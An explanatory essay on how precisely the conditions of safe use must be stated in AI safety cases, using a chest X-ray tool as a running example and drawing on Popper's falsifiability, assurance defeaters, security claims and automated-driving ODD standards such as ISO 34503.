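# How precisely must the conditions of safe use of an AI system be described?

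## Why does a safety claim need a description of where the system is used?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment, usually before a major decision such as whether to build the system or put it into service. More recently, researchers have adapted the method to AI, first for narrow systems such as pedestrian detectors and then for general-purpose models.

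The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, and concede that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible, without conclusive evidence that it is useful. They describe a shift away from regulation by compliance. The regulator now sets a goal, and the company that builds or runs the system has to argue that it meets the goal. The company chooses its own argument, so it also has to spell out what the argument is about.

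The British Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) gives a much-cited definition, which requires the argument to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The application is the job the system does. The ministry's glossary defines the operating environment as all the external conditions, natural or induced, that act on the system at a given moment. People who diagram safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a common graphical language, attach this information to a claim through a separate element called a context node, as *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) describes.

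A safety claim needs to describe both the system and where it is used because danger often comes from the combination of the two. The Ministry of Defence warns its contractors that a normal function, or a fault that contributes to no hazard, can become hazardous when the equipment is used in a new environment. Suppose an AI tool that flags suspected findings on chest X-rays for a doctor misses one collapsed lung in twenty. In a department where a radiologist reads every image anyway, a miss usually does little harm. In an emergency room at night, where a junior doctor sends patients home if no flag appears, the same miss can kill someone, even though the software and its error rate are identical. For this sort of reason, the ministry's guidance for project teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), lists a change in the operating environment or the equipment's role among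 the events that should prompt a revision of the safety case, along with structural modifications and accidents.

### Conditions, harm and rate

Most safety claims fit one general form:

*In conditions C, harm H occurs at a rate below r.*

In symbols, the claim is P(H | C) < r, and it must also specify the unit, such as per image, per hour of driving or per year. Tests only estimate the rate, so a complete claim also states a degree of confidence, say 95 per cent. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives a standard definition of a claim as a true-false statement about limits on a property's values and about the uncertainty that the values fall within those limits.

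*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an example safety case for an imaginary general-purpose model. H is an event that kills 1,000 people or more, and r is a probability of one in ten million per year. C specifies that anyone with a free online account can reach the model, and that a second AI system monitors activity and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. C also covers only one year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build software around it, and a limited amount of extra training, after which the developer must prepare a new safety case. The numbers are only illustrative, but the sketch includes all the parts, which is less common than one might expect.

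Safety claims often omit the rate r. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* and found that AI safety cases mostly make conditional claims, so they usually include some version of C. They are weaker on acceptability. Many claim that a system is "no worse than" another without establishing how safe the other system is or setting a numerical threshold. The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, and r puts a number on "unacceptable". Suppose a hospital finds three missed collapsed lungs in ten thousand images. Without r, neither a developer who calls that a success nor a critic who calls it a failure is mistaken.

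Leaving out H causes a less obvious problem, because people mean different things by harm. The Ministry of Defence counts only adverse effects on people (death, injury and damage to health). *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) also counts undesirable effects on property, the environment, society and "mission outcomes". If an X-ray tool raises so many false alarms that the reading queue doubles, it has done harm by the second definition, but not by the first until the delay hurts a patient. A developer who measures only missed findings and a hospital manager who worries about the queue can agree that the tool is "safe" while talking about different events.

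In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, a safety question about a language model makes sense only once somebody has specified a context. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive emails to get people to open a malicious link or attachment. Such an email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline. The malicious content is in the web page or attachment, which the model can't access, so the only way to stop a model from writing phishing emails is to stop it from writing emails. Their exceptions include content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated sexual images of children.

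A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects that it sometimes makes sense to put safeguards in the model itself. That seems right as a point about where to intervene, but it does not let anyone state a rate of harm without conditions. A figure for how often a model refuses dangerous requests still comes from a particular set of requests, which testers sent through a particular interface, and that set is a C even if nobody wrote it down. The disagreement does reflect a split in practice. Habli and colleagues contrast safety cases for AI that has a clearly defined purpose with the newer ones for frontier models, which examine a model's capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment.

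Writing C down does not make people stay inside it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) deals with this by separating the probability of failure within a "target application scope" from the probability that use stays within that scope at all. A little arithmetic shows why the separation matters. If a share p of all use falls inside C, and nobody knows anything about the rest, then the overall rate of harm could be as high as

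p × r + (1 − p).

Suppose r is 1 in 1,000 and 2 per cent of use falls outside C. In the worst case, where the system fails every time it is used outside C, the overall failure rate is about 21 in 1,000, and nearly all of the failures come from that 2 per cent. Real tools will not fail every time they are used outside their scope, so this figure is an upper bound. Still, even a very low r may be a poor guide to what happens in a hospital that ignores the description.

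C also depends on where the system stops and its surroundings begin. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that a safety case state what lies inside the boundary, what counts as environment, what is out of scope, and how the system may change over the period of the claim. In its example, a company called RobotCorp runs a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. RobotCorp vouches for the agent as it has configured it, and treats the underlying model, the internet and the law as environment. For the X-ray tool, one could draw the boundary around the software alone, the software and the scanner, or the software, the scanner and the radiologist.

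Two industries have long written C down. In automated driving, engineers specify an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as weather, geography, time of day and type of road. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) states that nobody can guarantee any level of safety outside the ODD.

Makers of medical devices write an intended-use statement instead of an ODD. It starts from the device's general purpose, which European and British law calls the "intended purpose", rather than from the surroundings. Makers also give the indications for use, which are the medical condition and the patients the device is for.

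A general term for both is *scope statement*, the part of a safety claim that specifies who may use the system, where, on what and for what purpose.

### Breadth, granularity and vagueness

When somebody complains that a scope statement is "too loose", the complaint could be about any of three properties.

For any situation in which someone could use the tool, the statement may include it, exclude it, or leave it undecided because no rule settles the case. *Breadth* is how many of these situations the statement includes, and *vagueness* is how many it leaves undecided. *Granularity* is how many different groups of situations can be told apart using the statement's own terms.

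Here are three scope statements for the X-ray tool.

1. "For clinical use."
2. "For adult chest X-rays in hospitals."
3. "For flagging suspected pneumothorax on chest X-rays of patients aged 18 to 89, taken from back to front on fixed digital machines in hospital radiology departments, where a radiologist reads every image."

(Pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse.)

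"For clinical use" is broad enough to cover children, bedside machines, village clinics and any kind of finding. It distinguishes only between clinical and non-clinical use, and even that boundary is blurry. For example, a research study that scans healthy volunteers and sends unusual results to their doctors might or might not count as clinical use.

The description "for adult chest X-rays in hospitals" is narrower because it specifies age, type of image and setting. It is still vague in some cases, such as a seventeen-year-old on an adult ward or an outpatient building that the hospital owns across town. It also does not mention the scanner, the view, the finding or who reads the image, but these omissions make it coarse rather than vague. Read literally, a statement that does not mention scanners includes all scanners. Someone may well suspect that the writer never thought about scanners,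 but the wording is clear and the doubt is about the evidence for the claim.

The pneumothorax statement specifies six attributes: age range, scanner type, view, setting, reader and finding. It is much narrower and finer than the other two, and for most images it is clear whether the conditions are met. But "a radiologist reads every image" doesn't specify whether the reading must happen before the patient goes home, or whether a trainee counts.

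How narrow, how fine and how vague a statement is are three separate properties. People probably confuse them because they often change together, as they do in this list, where each statement is narrower, finer and less vague than the one before. The free-account condition in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues is very broad but nearly exact, because a login determines who is covered. "For good-quality images of otherwise healthy adults in well-run departments" is narrow but vague, because every phrase excludes something without giving a rule for what it excludes. Heyn and colleagues heard the same complaint about driving from engineers they interviewed, who could not tell what "in good weather conditions" means.

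A statement can also draw finer distinctions without becoming narrower. A developer could keep the scope as "adult chest X-rays in hospitals" but split the patients at age 65 and promise a separate rate of harm for each group. Finer distinctions can still leave a statement vague. For example, grading images as poor, fair or good adds two new borders to argue about unless somebody defines the grades.

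### Who reads a scope statement

Different people use the description for different purposes. Lee and colleagues describe developers who use a safety case to demonstrate their design and testing, regulators who check compliance before approval, and auditors who maintain accountability across versions. These readers also need different levels of detail. According to ASEMS, the person who approves a safety case report needs a concise summary of why the system is safe, whereas a regulator needs considerably more technical detail, with references to low-level documents.

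The developer of the X-ray tool needs the scope early because it determines which images to collect for training. Heyn and colleagues point out that the choice of training data limits a model to the conditions in those data, often without anyone stating that limit. They interviewed 13 people, most of them at car makers and their suppliers, and found that the engineers who built the driving functions often had no part in defining the operating conditions and later misread or questioned them. Different car makers, and even different teams within one, approached the ODD differently, which confused the suppliers. A tester of the X-ray tool needs a rule for deciding whether each image belongs in the test set, and a list of the groups that need images of their own.

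A buyer needs to know whether the description fits their own hospital. A hospital that takes a third of its chest X-rays with portable machines at the bedside can see from the words "fixed digital machines" that the description doesn't cover those X-rays. The words "for clinical use" are too vague to show this. Ministry of Defence contracts require suppliers to give whoever integrates or operates the equipment enough information to meet their own safety duties, including the assumptions and limitations on safe use.

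A radiographer using the system on a night shift with a queue of patients has no time to read six attributes and may want a single line on the screen, such as "not for children, not for bedside images". The military equivalent is the command summary, which the Ministry of Defence describes as a distillation of the safety case report for the commanding officer or manager who runs the system in service. But a radiographer who works from the short line will let through images that the full statement excludes, such as those of a patient aged 93. When a project goes ahead with limits on use, ASEMS tells the responsible official to ask how the limits will reach the people who need to know them, how they will be enforced, and whether several limits might interact to make the system less safe.

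## Can a vague scope statement make a safety claim impossible to refute?

Suppose the short line on the radiographer's screen reads "safe when used appropriately". Few people would disagree with it, but it is hard to think of anything that could show it is wrong. The argument against phrases like this has four steps.

1. A claim can guide a decision only if some possible observation would count against it.
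2. A safety claim concerns only the cases inside its conditions C.
3. If nobody can settle whether a case is inside C without knowing how it turned out, then a defender of the claim can move every failure outside C afterwards.
4. So no observation counts against the claim, and the claim cannot guide a decision.

Requiring a safety claim to be refutable has a practical purpose. Suppose one X-ray tool misses one collapsed lung in twenty and another misses half of them. If "safe when used appropriately" is compatible with any track record, both makers can truthfully print it on the box, and a hospital can't use it to decide which tool to buy.

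A safety claim can reasonably be limited to conditions C. If somebody uses a tool on a six-year-old and it fails, the failure doesn't count against a claim that the tool is safe for adults. That seems fair, because the child's age was on the request form before anyone ran the tool.

If a developer claims only that an AI tool for reading chest X-rays is safe when used "appropriately", it can explain away any failure. Suppose the tool misses a collapsed lung in a patient who lay slightly twisted, and the developer replies that appropriate use requires a straight image. When the tool misses one in a patient with a pacemaker, the developer replies that appropriate use requires a clear view of the lung. After a third miss, it points out that the radiographer was at the end of a double shift. Each reply sounds reasonable, and some may be right. But nobody wrote these conditions down beforehand,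 and the developer still counts the tool's successes on twisted patients. If the tool misses 30 of 600 collapsed lungs and the developer excludes all 30, the tool has a perfect record of 570 out of 570, and excluding 300 misses would also leave it with a perfect record.

Vagueness only makes this possible. Somebody still has to do it, and an honest developer might not.

### Popper on what could count against a theory

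The idea that a claim should be open to refutation is most closely associated with the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1962) traces it to Vienna in 1919, where his friends saw confirmations of Marx, Freud and Adler everywhere. Popper once told Alfred Adler, a psychologist who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority, about a child who did not seem to fit the theory. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler had presumably now added this case to that experience.

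Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that starlight passing near the sun would bend, and observers could check this during an eclipse. If they had found no shift in the stars' positions, that would have been strong evidence against the theory. Popper concluded that evidence supports a theory only if it comes from a test the theory could have failed, and that people must agree beforehand which observations would refute it. He accused astrologers of a "soothsayer's trick" because they made predictions so vague that they could hardly fail.

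Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, calls a theory falsifiable if it unambiguously divides all possible reports of single facts, true or false, into those it contradicts and those it permits. There must be at least one report of each sort. He calls the reports that contradict the theory its potential falsifiers. For the claim that the X-ray tool never misses a collapsed lung inside C, a potential falsifier might be "on 4 May the tool raised no flag for this patient, who was inside C and had a collapsed lung". When C is "appropriate use", nobody can tell which reports contradict the claim, so the claim does not divide them unambiguously.

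In a footnote, Popper discusses Cornelius's suggestion that a melting point of about 335°C is part of the definition of lead. On that view, a metal that resembled lead in every other way but melted at a different temperature would not be lead, so no experiment could show that anyone was wrong about lead's melting point. Popper replied that we can identify the element by its atomic structure (atomic number 82), which makes its melting point a matter of fact that we could be wrong about. A claim that a system is safe under "appropriate use" would be just as impossible to refute if use counted as appropriate only when it ended well. Specifying the patient's age and the type of scanner can avoid this, because they identify the case independently of the result, as the atomic number does for lead.

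Popper admitted that logic alone cannot stop someone determined to defend a theory. The defender can always blame the instruments, add a convenient assumption, redefine a word or call the experimenter a liar. Popper quoted a remark from the chemist Joseph Black's lectures, published in 1803, that a "nice adaptation of conditions" will make almost any hypothesis agree with the facts. So whether a theory is falsifiable depends partly on how people treat it, and Popper proposed rules for treating it honestly. Under these rules, people may change a definition only if they do so openly, and they must then examine the result afresh as a new theory.

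This rule matters when a developer has a good reason to redraw the scope. Suppose that 200 of the 600 patients with collapsed lungs lay twisted, and that the tool missed 12 of those 200 and 18 of the other 400. Its overall miss rate is 5 per cent. If the developer removes only the 12 misses, the rate falls to 18 out of 588, or about 3.1 per cent. Removing all 200 twisted patients gives 18 out of 400, or 4.5 per cent, which is barely better than the original rate. The 4.5 per cent also comes from the same images that suggested the exclusion, so the developer needs new images to test the new claim.

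### Broad claims are easy to refute

A safety claim can be broad and still be refutable. Popper considers one statement more falsifiable than another if everything that would refute the second would also refute the first, but not the reverse. His example compares the claim that all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles with the claim that all planets do. A planet with an elliptical orbit would refute both claims, while a comet with an elliptical orbit would refute only the first.

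An absolute safety claim has the same form:

*For every case x, if x is inside C, then x does not end in harm.*

The wider the range of conditions a safety claim covers, the more cases could refute it. "Safe everywhere" is therefore the easiest safety claim to refute, because one harmful failure anywhere is enough. If the developer restricts the claim to hospitals, failures in village clinics no longer refute it, and restricting it further to adults also excludes failures in children.

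Claims about rates are a little more complicated. Suppose a developer promises a miss rate below 5 per cent across all adults. In a test, the tool misses 15 of 500 collapsed lungs in patients under 65 and 9 of 100 in older patients. The overall rate is 4 per cent, which meets the promise, although the rate among older patients is 9 per cent. The same promise about older patients alone would have failed. The broad promise doesn't imply the narrow one, and we cannot rank them by Popper's method.

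The developer could also promise a rate below 5 per cent in each age group separately. That implies the overall promise and rules out more, since it would fail on these figures. Drawing a line at age 65 therefore strengthens the claim when the developer uses it to make a separate promise for each group, and usually weakens the claim when the developer uses it to drop a group.

Popper's view that scientists should prefer theories that rule out a lot doesn't obviously apply to a hospital assessing safety claims. Physicists learn something when a bold theory fails, but a bold safety claim may fail because a patient went home with a collapsed lung. A narrow claim may also be the only one that is true. It offers no assurance about anyone outside its conditions, which is acceptable as long as readers can see who those people are.

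### Descriptions that fit only one case

A scope statement can also be too exact to test. Suppose a developer promises that the tool is safe "for men aged 54 who weigh 81 kilograms, on scanner 3 of one named hospital, in the week of 4 May". It is easy to tell who is covered, but perhaps only one patient will ever fit the description. If the tool misses his collapsed lung, nobody can check a second case to find out whether the miss was bad luck. After the week ends, no new case can arise, so no future failure could refute the claim.

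According to Popper, a few stray observations rarely overthrow a theory, and researchers reject it only when they find an effect that contradicts it and that others can reproduce. Physicists sometimes see an effect in the laboratory that later disappears, and no serious physicist would publish an effect without being able to give instructions for reproducing it. Yet nobody can repeat an experiment exactly, because researchers can only hold certain conditions constant, within limits.

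A usable description of C therefore has to leave most things out. When the developer of the X-ray tool leaves out the patient's weight, they assume that weight makes no important difference to the result. That assumption might be wrong, but without assumptions like it there would be no group of similar cases to count.

Excessive detail in a scope statement is more suspicious when developers add it one failure at a time. A developer could respond to every miss with an exact new exclusion, starting with pacemakers, then patients whose bodies are twisted, then anyone scanned on a certain Tuesday. Each version of the scope statement would be clear. But Popper accepts an assumption added to save a theory if it makes the theory more testable. If the developer excludes pacemakers because their wires hide the edge of the lung, then other wires in the same place should also cause misses, and a tester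 can check whether they do. Excluding one Tuesday leads to no such prediction.

### What a defender of vague wording could reply

One reply is that no number of failures strictly refutes a claim about a rate. A fair coin could land heads a thousand times in a row. Popper took this seriously, because it meant that the probability statements physicists regularly use were not falsifiable by his own definition. He answered that physicists decide to treat extremely improbable events as ruled out. Without some such decision, people could explain away anything, even the law of gravity, as a series of coincidences.

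Testers can decide before they begin what would count as failure. They might agree to reject the claim "misses at most one in twenty" if the tool misses four or more of the next 20 collapsed lungs inside C. A tool that misses exactly one in twenty would fail this test through bad luck only about 1.6 per cent of the time, but 20 cases are too few to catch every bad tool.

A rule like this doesn't fix a vague C, though. If the tool misses four cases, the developer can save the claim by arguing that just one of them fell outside C. So a vague C can make a rate claim hard to refute even when most cases are clear.

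Vague words also have clear central cases, which limits the argument. If a trained radiographer takes a straight image of a 40-year-old on a fixed machine, and a radiologist reads it at once, nobody could seriously call that inappropriate use. If the tool missed half of the collapsed lungs in such cases, the safety claim would be false on any reasonable reading.

One can test how much the vagueness matters by resolving every doubt in the developer's favour, counting doubtful successes as inside C and doubtful failures as outside it. Suppose the tool misses 60 collapsed lungs out of 600, and 20 of the misses are doubtful. Without those 20, the rate is 40 out of 580, or about 6.9 per cent, which still breaks a promise of at most 5 per cent. If 35 of the misses were doubtful, the rate would be 25 out of 565, or about 4.4 per cent, which is within the promised limit. The second situation may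 be quite common, because a strange or poor-quality image is more likely both to cause a miss and to look like improper use.

A defender could also say that courts and regulators will settle the meaning later, and regulators sometimes do this well. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) describes an American aviation regulation that requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" without defining the phrase. A separate Federal Aviation Administration circular explains that such a failure should not be expected during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. It also offers one in a billion per flight-hour as an aid to judgement. This example concerns the rate r, not the conditions C, but it shows that a vague phrase is not a problem if another document clarifies it before anyone needs to apply it.

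If a court first considers the word "appropriate" after a patient has died, its ruling may make the next case clearer. The judge has less reason than the developer to favour either answer, but may still find it hard to ignore the death. A hospital could avoid this influence by giving a panel the request forms and images without the results and asking which uses were appropriate. If the panel members mostly agree, the word was clearer than it looked, but if they don't, the scope statement needs revising.

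### Defeaters need a definite claim

The most fundamental objection is that safety arguments don't need to be falsifiable, because they are not scientific theories. They are more like arguments in court, which people accept for good reasons but may have to give up when new facts emerge.

Kaas and Habli (2024) argue in *Assuring AI safety* that a claim backed by a proper safety case counts as knowledge, but fallible knowledge that new facts can undermine. Safety engineers and philosophers call such a fact or doubt a defeater. *Certus* (2025), a proposal for calculating confidence in safety arguments, describes a defeater as a reason to doubt the claim it is attached to. Kaas and Habli give the example of an AI system that predicts when an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. The system may be acceptably safe in one hospital with trained staff, but moving it to another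 hospital or letting untrained staff use it could undermine the claim that it is safe.

Rushby asks for *indefeasible* arguments, meaning that people have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their minds. He uses Bertrand Russell's example of a stopped clock. Alice looks at a clock that stopped at two o'clock, exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief that it is two o'clock is true only by luck, because she never considered whether the clock was working. A software team makes the same mistake if it trusts its test results without checking that the tests used the version now on sale.

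Robin Bloomfield and Rushby built a method around this idea. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for a systematic search for defeaters. As a result, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the main claim has no support until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) summarises Bloomfield and Rushby's view that confidence has positive, negative and residual-doubt sides, so it can't be reduced to a single number.

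"Indefeasible" means nearly the opposite of "irrefutable", though the words sound similar. People make an argument indefeasible by searching hard for problems and dealing with them, whereas they make it irrefutable by setting it up so that nothing could count as a problem.

The search for defeaters depends on a definite C. A move to a new hospital undermines the ventilator claim only because the claim specified a hospital. If the claim were "safe when used appropriately", the developer could answer questions about portable scanners or twisted patients by saying that those uses are not appropriate. The developer could dismiss every defeater this way without running a test. This may be worse than having no review, because the file would list many doubts that appear to have been resolved.

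Writing an assumption down lets reviewers challenge it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examines an argument that its fictional company, RobotCorp, adopted from Google DeepMind. One of the argument's assumptions is that evidence about human stealth also applies to stealth by an AI system, and the paper raises a defeater against it. Another defeater is that the argument does not cover harm that requires no stealth.

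A safety argument can be open to defeaters and also include a claim that evidence could refute. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which presents a safety argument for an AI system that makes predictions, assumes that a certain band of possible predictors adds little risk. It says that finding many dangerous predictors in that band would falsify this assumption, and that tests can refute the assumption but cannot establish it on their own.

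Kaas and Habli's view seems to require something similar. They insist that a safety claim is descriptive, like a statement about the strength of a lift cable. Somebody decides how strong the cable *ought* to be earlier, when setting the requirement. If a safety claim describes the world, some possible outcome should make it false. They are right that people can reasonably hold such a claim without being certain of it, but the claim should still be incompatible with some results.

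### Security claims that nobody can refute

Computer security has a similar problem. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, starts from the fact that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no period without break-ins shows that it is secure, because one could happen tomorrow.

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, gives a short proof that no observation can refute the claim that some measure X is *necessary* for security. Let Y be the set of all systems that will avoid bad outcomes. The claim means that every system in Y has X, so refuting it would require finding a system that is in Y but lacks X, and nobody can observe that a system is in Y. Herley has used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that such a password is insecure.

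The claim that X is *sufficient* for security, by contrast, means that every system with X is secure, so a single break-in to a system with X refutes it.

"Safe in C" is a claim that staying inside C is sufficient to avoid harm, or to keep it rare. Herley's proof therefore does not show that safety claims are unfalsifiable. If anything, it helps explain why a clear one can be refuted.

The proof does apply to some claims about the boundary of C. One example is "The tool is unsafe unless a radiologist reads every image," which is a claim that a condition is necessary. If "unsafe" only means that harm will happen at some point, no amount of safe use without a radiologist can refute the claim. Stating a rate, such as more than one harmful miss per thousand images, makes it testable.

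Herley also describes how the list of security advice grows, because new attacks can add to it but no observation ever removes anything. Someone who followed the advice to use a different strong password for each of 100 accounts could have to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 places of pi. Exclusions from C could easily pile up in the same way. A failure on a portable scanner is a reason to exclude portable scanners, and once hospitals stop using the tool on them, nobody collects the evidence that might justify including them again.

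The closest parallel is in security advice, which often depends on a vague condition such as "given a sufficiently motivated attacker". Herley points out that this condition is so elastic that nobody can convincingly argue it has been met. If somebody ignores the advice and nothing happens, the adviser can always say that the attackers weren't motivated enough. Similarly, if a safety claim applies only when a system is used "appropriately", its defender can blame any bad outcome on inappropriate use. Herley's remedy is to state explicitly the conditions under which a measure should make an observable difference.

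None of this requires deciding whether security or safety engineering is a science. Herley takes no position on whether falsifiability separates science from non-science. In *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, Herley and van Oorschot found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research.

### A test for any scope statement

The argument at the start of this section depends on people being unable to settle membership in C without knowing the outcome. That suggests a short test:

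*Can an outsider decide whether a case is inside C, before the outcome, from records that will exist?*

Someone outside the developer's organization should decide, because the developer has a reason to prefer one answer. A hospital's own safety officer might be suitable, but not if the decision depends on knowledge that only the developer has.

An outsider should be able to tell which cases a scope statement covers before knowing their outcomes. This requirement rules out phrases that look like conditions but depend on the result, such as "where a radiologist reads every image carefully." If the radiologist overlooks a collapsed lung, the oversight itself looks like evidence that the reading was not careful. The outsider can sort the cases months later, as long as nobody tells them how the cases ended.

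The records matter because investigators usually arrive after the events they need to check. Popper imagines someone who goes to the New York zoo to check a report of white ravens and hears that the birds have died. The visitor can still question witnesses and look at documents. With the X-ray tool, the image file may show which scanner took the picture, but if nobody records whether the patient was in bed, a condition about bedside use is hard to check later.

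Here is how the test applies to some phrases, including the engineers' complaint about weather that Heyn and colleagues reported and a sample claim from Lee and colleagues that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents "within approved enterprise environments".

| Phrase | Can an outsider decide? | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "when used appropriately" | Only in the clearest cases | A list of the conditions that make use appropriate |
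| "in good weather conditions" | On a dry day or in a blizzard, but not in drizzle | A limit on rainfall and a sensor that logs it |
| "for patients aged 18 to 89" | Yes, from the date of birth | Nothing |
| "within approved enterprise environments" | Only if somebody keeps a dated list of approvals | A list that outsiders can see |
| "where a radiologist reads every image" | Not if the time of reading is unclear | A deadline for the reading and a log of when it took place |

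A scope statement can pass this test even if the system is dangerous. Kaas and Habli note that a detailed description of the context at best lets people infer that someone has dealt with certain risks. A statement can also pass while covering only that one man in the week of 4 May, so it is worth asking how many future cases will fall inside C.

A small change could fix the radiologist condition. The developer could reword it as "where a radiologist opens the image before the patient leaves the department". An auditor could then check it by comparing two times in the hospital's records, without knowing whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

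## How do driving standards and environment ontologies describe operating conditions?

Engineers who build automated cars have worked harder than most at replacing phrases like "in good weather conditions" with conditions a sensor can measure. Most start from J3016, a document published by the American standards body SAE International, which sorts driving automation into six levels. At level 0 a person does all the driving, and at level 5 the car can handle any road conditions that a human driver could. At levels 1 to 4, a system works only in the conditions it was designed for, called its operational design domain (ODD).

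The 2021 version of J3016 defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a system or one of its features "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the traffic or the road that must be present or absent. ASAM, an association of car makers, suppliers and research institutes that writes standards for vehicle testing, distinguishes the ODD, which describes what the system is meant to handle, from the *operational domain*, which is what the world is really like. ASAM also specifies that each feature has only one ODD, so the ODD of a motorway feature that works by day and by night includes both.

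SAE's list of operating conditions begins with "including, but not limited to", so conditions it doesn't name may also count. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, criticizes SAE for never explaining what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is. ASAM's example of an ODD for a motorway system is a four-lane divided motorway in "dry conditions only". A reader could wonder whether that includes a road that is still wet an hour after the rain stops.

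### From weather to millimetres of rain

A taxonomy is a hierarchy of named attributes from which people can build a scope statement. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published one for automated driving, PAS 1883, in August 2020. This document, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), divides operating conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) kept these three branches in *Road Vehicles* (2023), which engineers usually call ISO 34503.

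Scenery covers whatever stays in one place, such as roads, junctions and traffic lights. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens, because its location doesn't change. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the automated vehicle itself.

Each branch divides further until it reaches something measurable. Here is one path from top to bottom:

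*environmental conditions → weather → rainfall → light rain → less than 2.5 mm per hour*

That is 2.5 litres of water per square metre of road per hour. The figure comes from ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), a draft of the same standard. According to the draft, if a system can handle light rain but nothing heavier, its developer has to specify the ODD "at this granularity". With such a limit, anyone with a rain gauge can work out whether a car driving in drizzle was inside its ODD.

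The draft also lets developers add time limits, such as "up to 2 minutes of heavy rainfall", and link one condition to another. In one example, a vehicle may drive at up to 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. If it does 60 km/h in rain, it has left its ODD. A list of separate limits couldn't express this, because 60 km/h and rain are each allowed on their own.

ISO fixes the vocabulary and some rules for using it. Developers must give an objective measure for every attribute. They may add attributes, but these must fit into the right place in the hierarchy and not conflict with the existing ones. They must also check how much of the ODD their test scenarios cover.

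Whoever writes the ODD chooses its level of detail. A city council that wants to buy a shuttle service may write one to say what it needs, while a manufacturer writes one to show what its vehicle can do, and the two may differ in detail. The manufacturer also sets the ODD's boundary. The ISO standard does not include test procedures for the attributes or requirements for monitoring them. So one developer can write "rainfall" and another "rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour", and both can comply.

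However, a developer who chooses the coarser wording takes on more responsibility. If they name an attribute high in the hierarchy, they must ensure that all its predefined sub-attributes are within the ODD, even those they never mention, so "rainfall" includes cloudbursts. This rule seems sensible because it makes coarse wording a broad claim, which is easy to refute, instead of a vague one.

ISO's draft requires developers to define attributes so that the system can detect, while driving, that it is approaching the edge of its ODD. The system can then ask the driver to take over, switch to a more limited mode or stop safely. Detecting conditions while driving is more demanding than letting an auditor sort cases from records months later. Some conditions are easy to write down but hard for a car to detect. Shakeri mentions smoke, for which a vehicle may have no sensor.

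ISO distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the set of conditions in the place where somebody wants to use the vehicle. The standard is not quite consistent about which is larger. It says that the target domain will often include more than the ODD, and a few lines later that the ODD can generally be expected to include more than the target domain. In practice, either can happen. If a town has steep cobbled lanes that the ODD doesn't include, the developer needs extra safety measures before the vehicle can work there.

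The 2023 text is still current, since ISO lists no later edition. BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025) explains that in 2025 BSI turned PAS 1883 from a rival taxonomy into a guide to ISO's, with more examples. In April 2025, ASAM (2025) released the first full version of OpenODD, a machine-readable data model for ODDs. Developers can use it to write an ODD in one format, translate it into another, such as a spreadsheet, and state rules for including or excluding particular conditions.

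### What it means when an ODD doesn't mention something

Suppose an ODD reads "motorways, in daylight, with rainfall below 2.5 mm per hour". The car comes to a tunnel, which the ODD doesn't mention.

Under a *restrictive* reading, the car must not enter any conditions that the ODD doesn't mention, while under a *permissive* reading, it may enter any that the ODD doesn't exclude. ASAM's approach allows developers to choose either reading for the whole ODD or for individual attributes. If they choose neither, two careful readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

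The same problem arises outside driving. The description "for adult chest X-rays in hospitals" doesn't mention scanners, so it includes every scanner if we read it permissively and none if we read it restrictively.

A restrictive reading keeps the car away from anything the writer forgot, whereas under a permissive reading the developer promises, without meaning to, that the car can handle it. But every real road has features that no list mentions, such as wet leaves, a mural on a bridge or a lorry with a mirrored tank, so a restrictive reading applied to all of them would exclude almost every real journey from the ODD. It would also give the developer an excuse after nearly any crash, because investigators can nearly always find something at the scene that the ODD left out.

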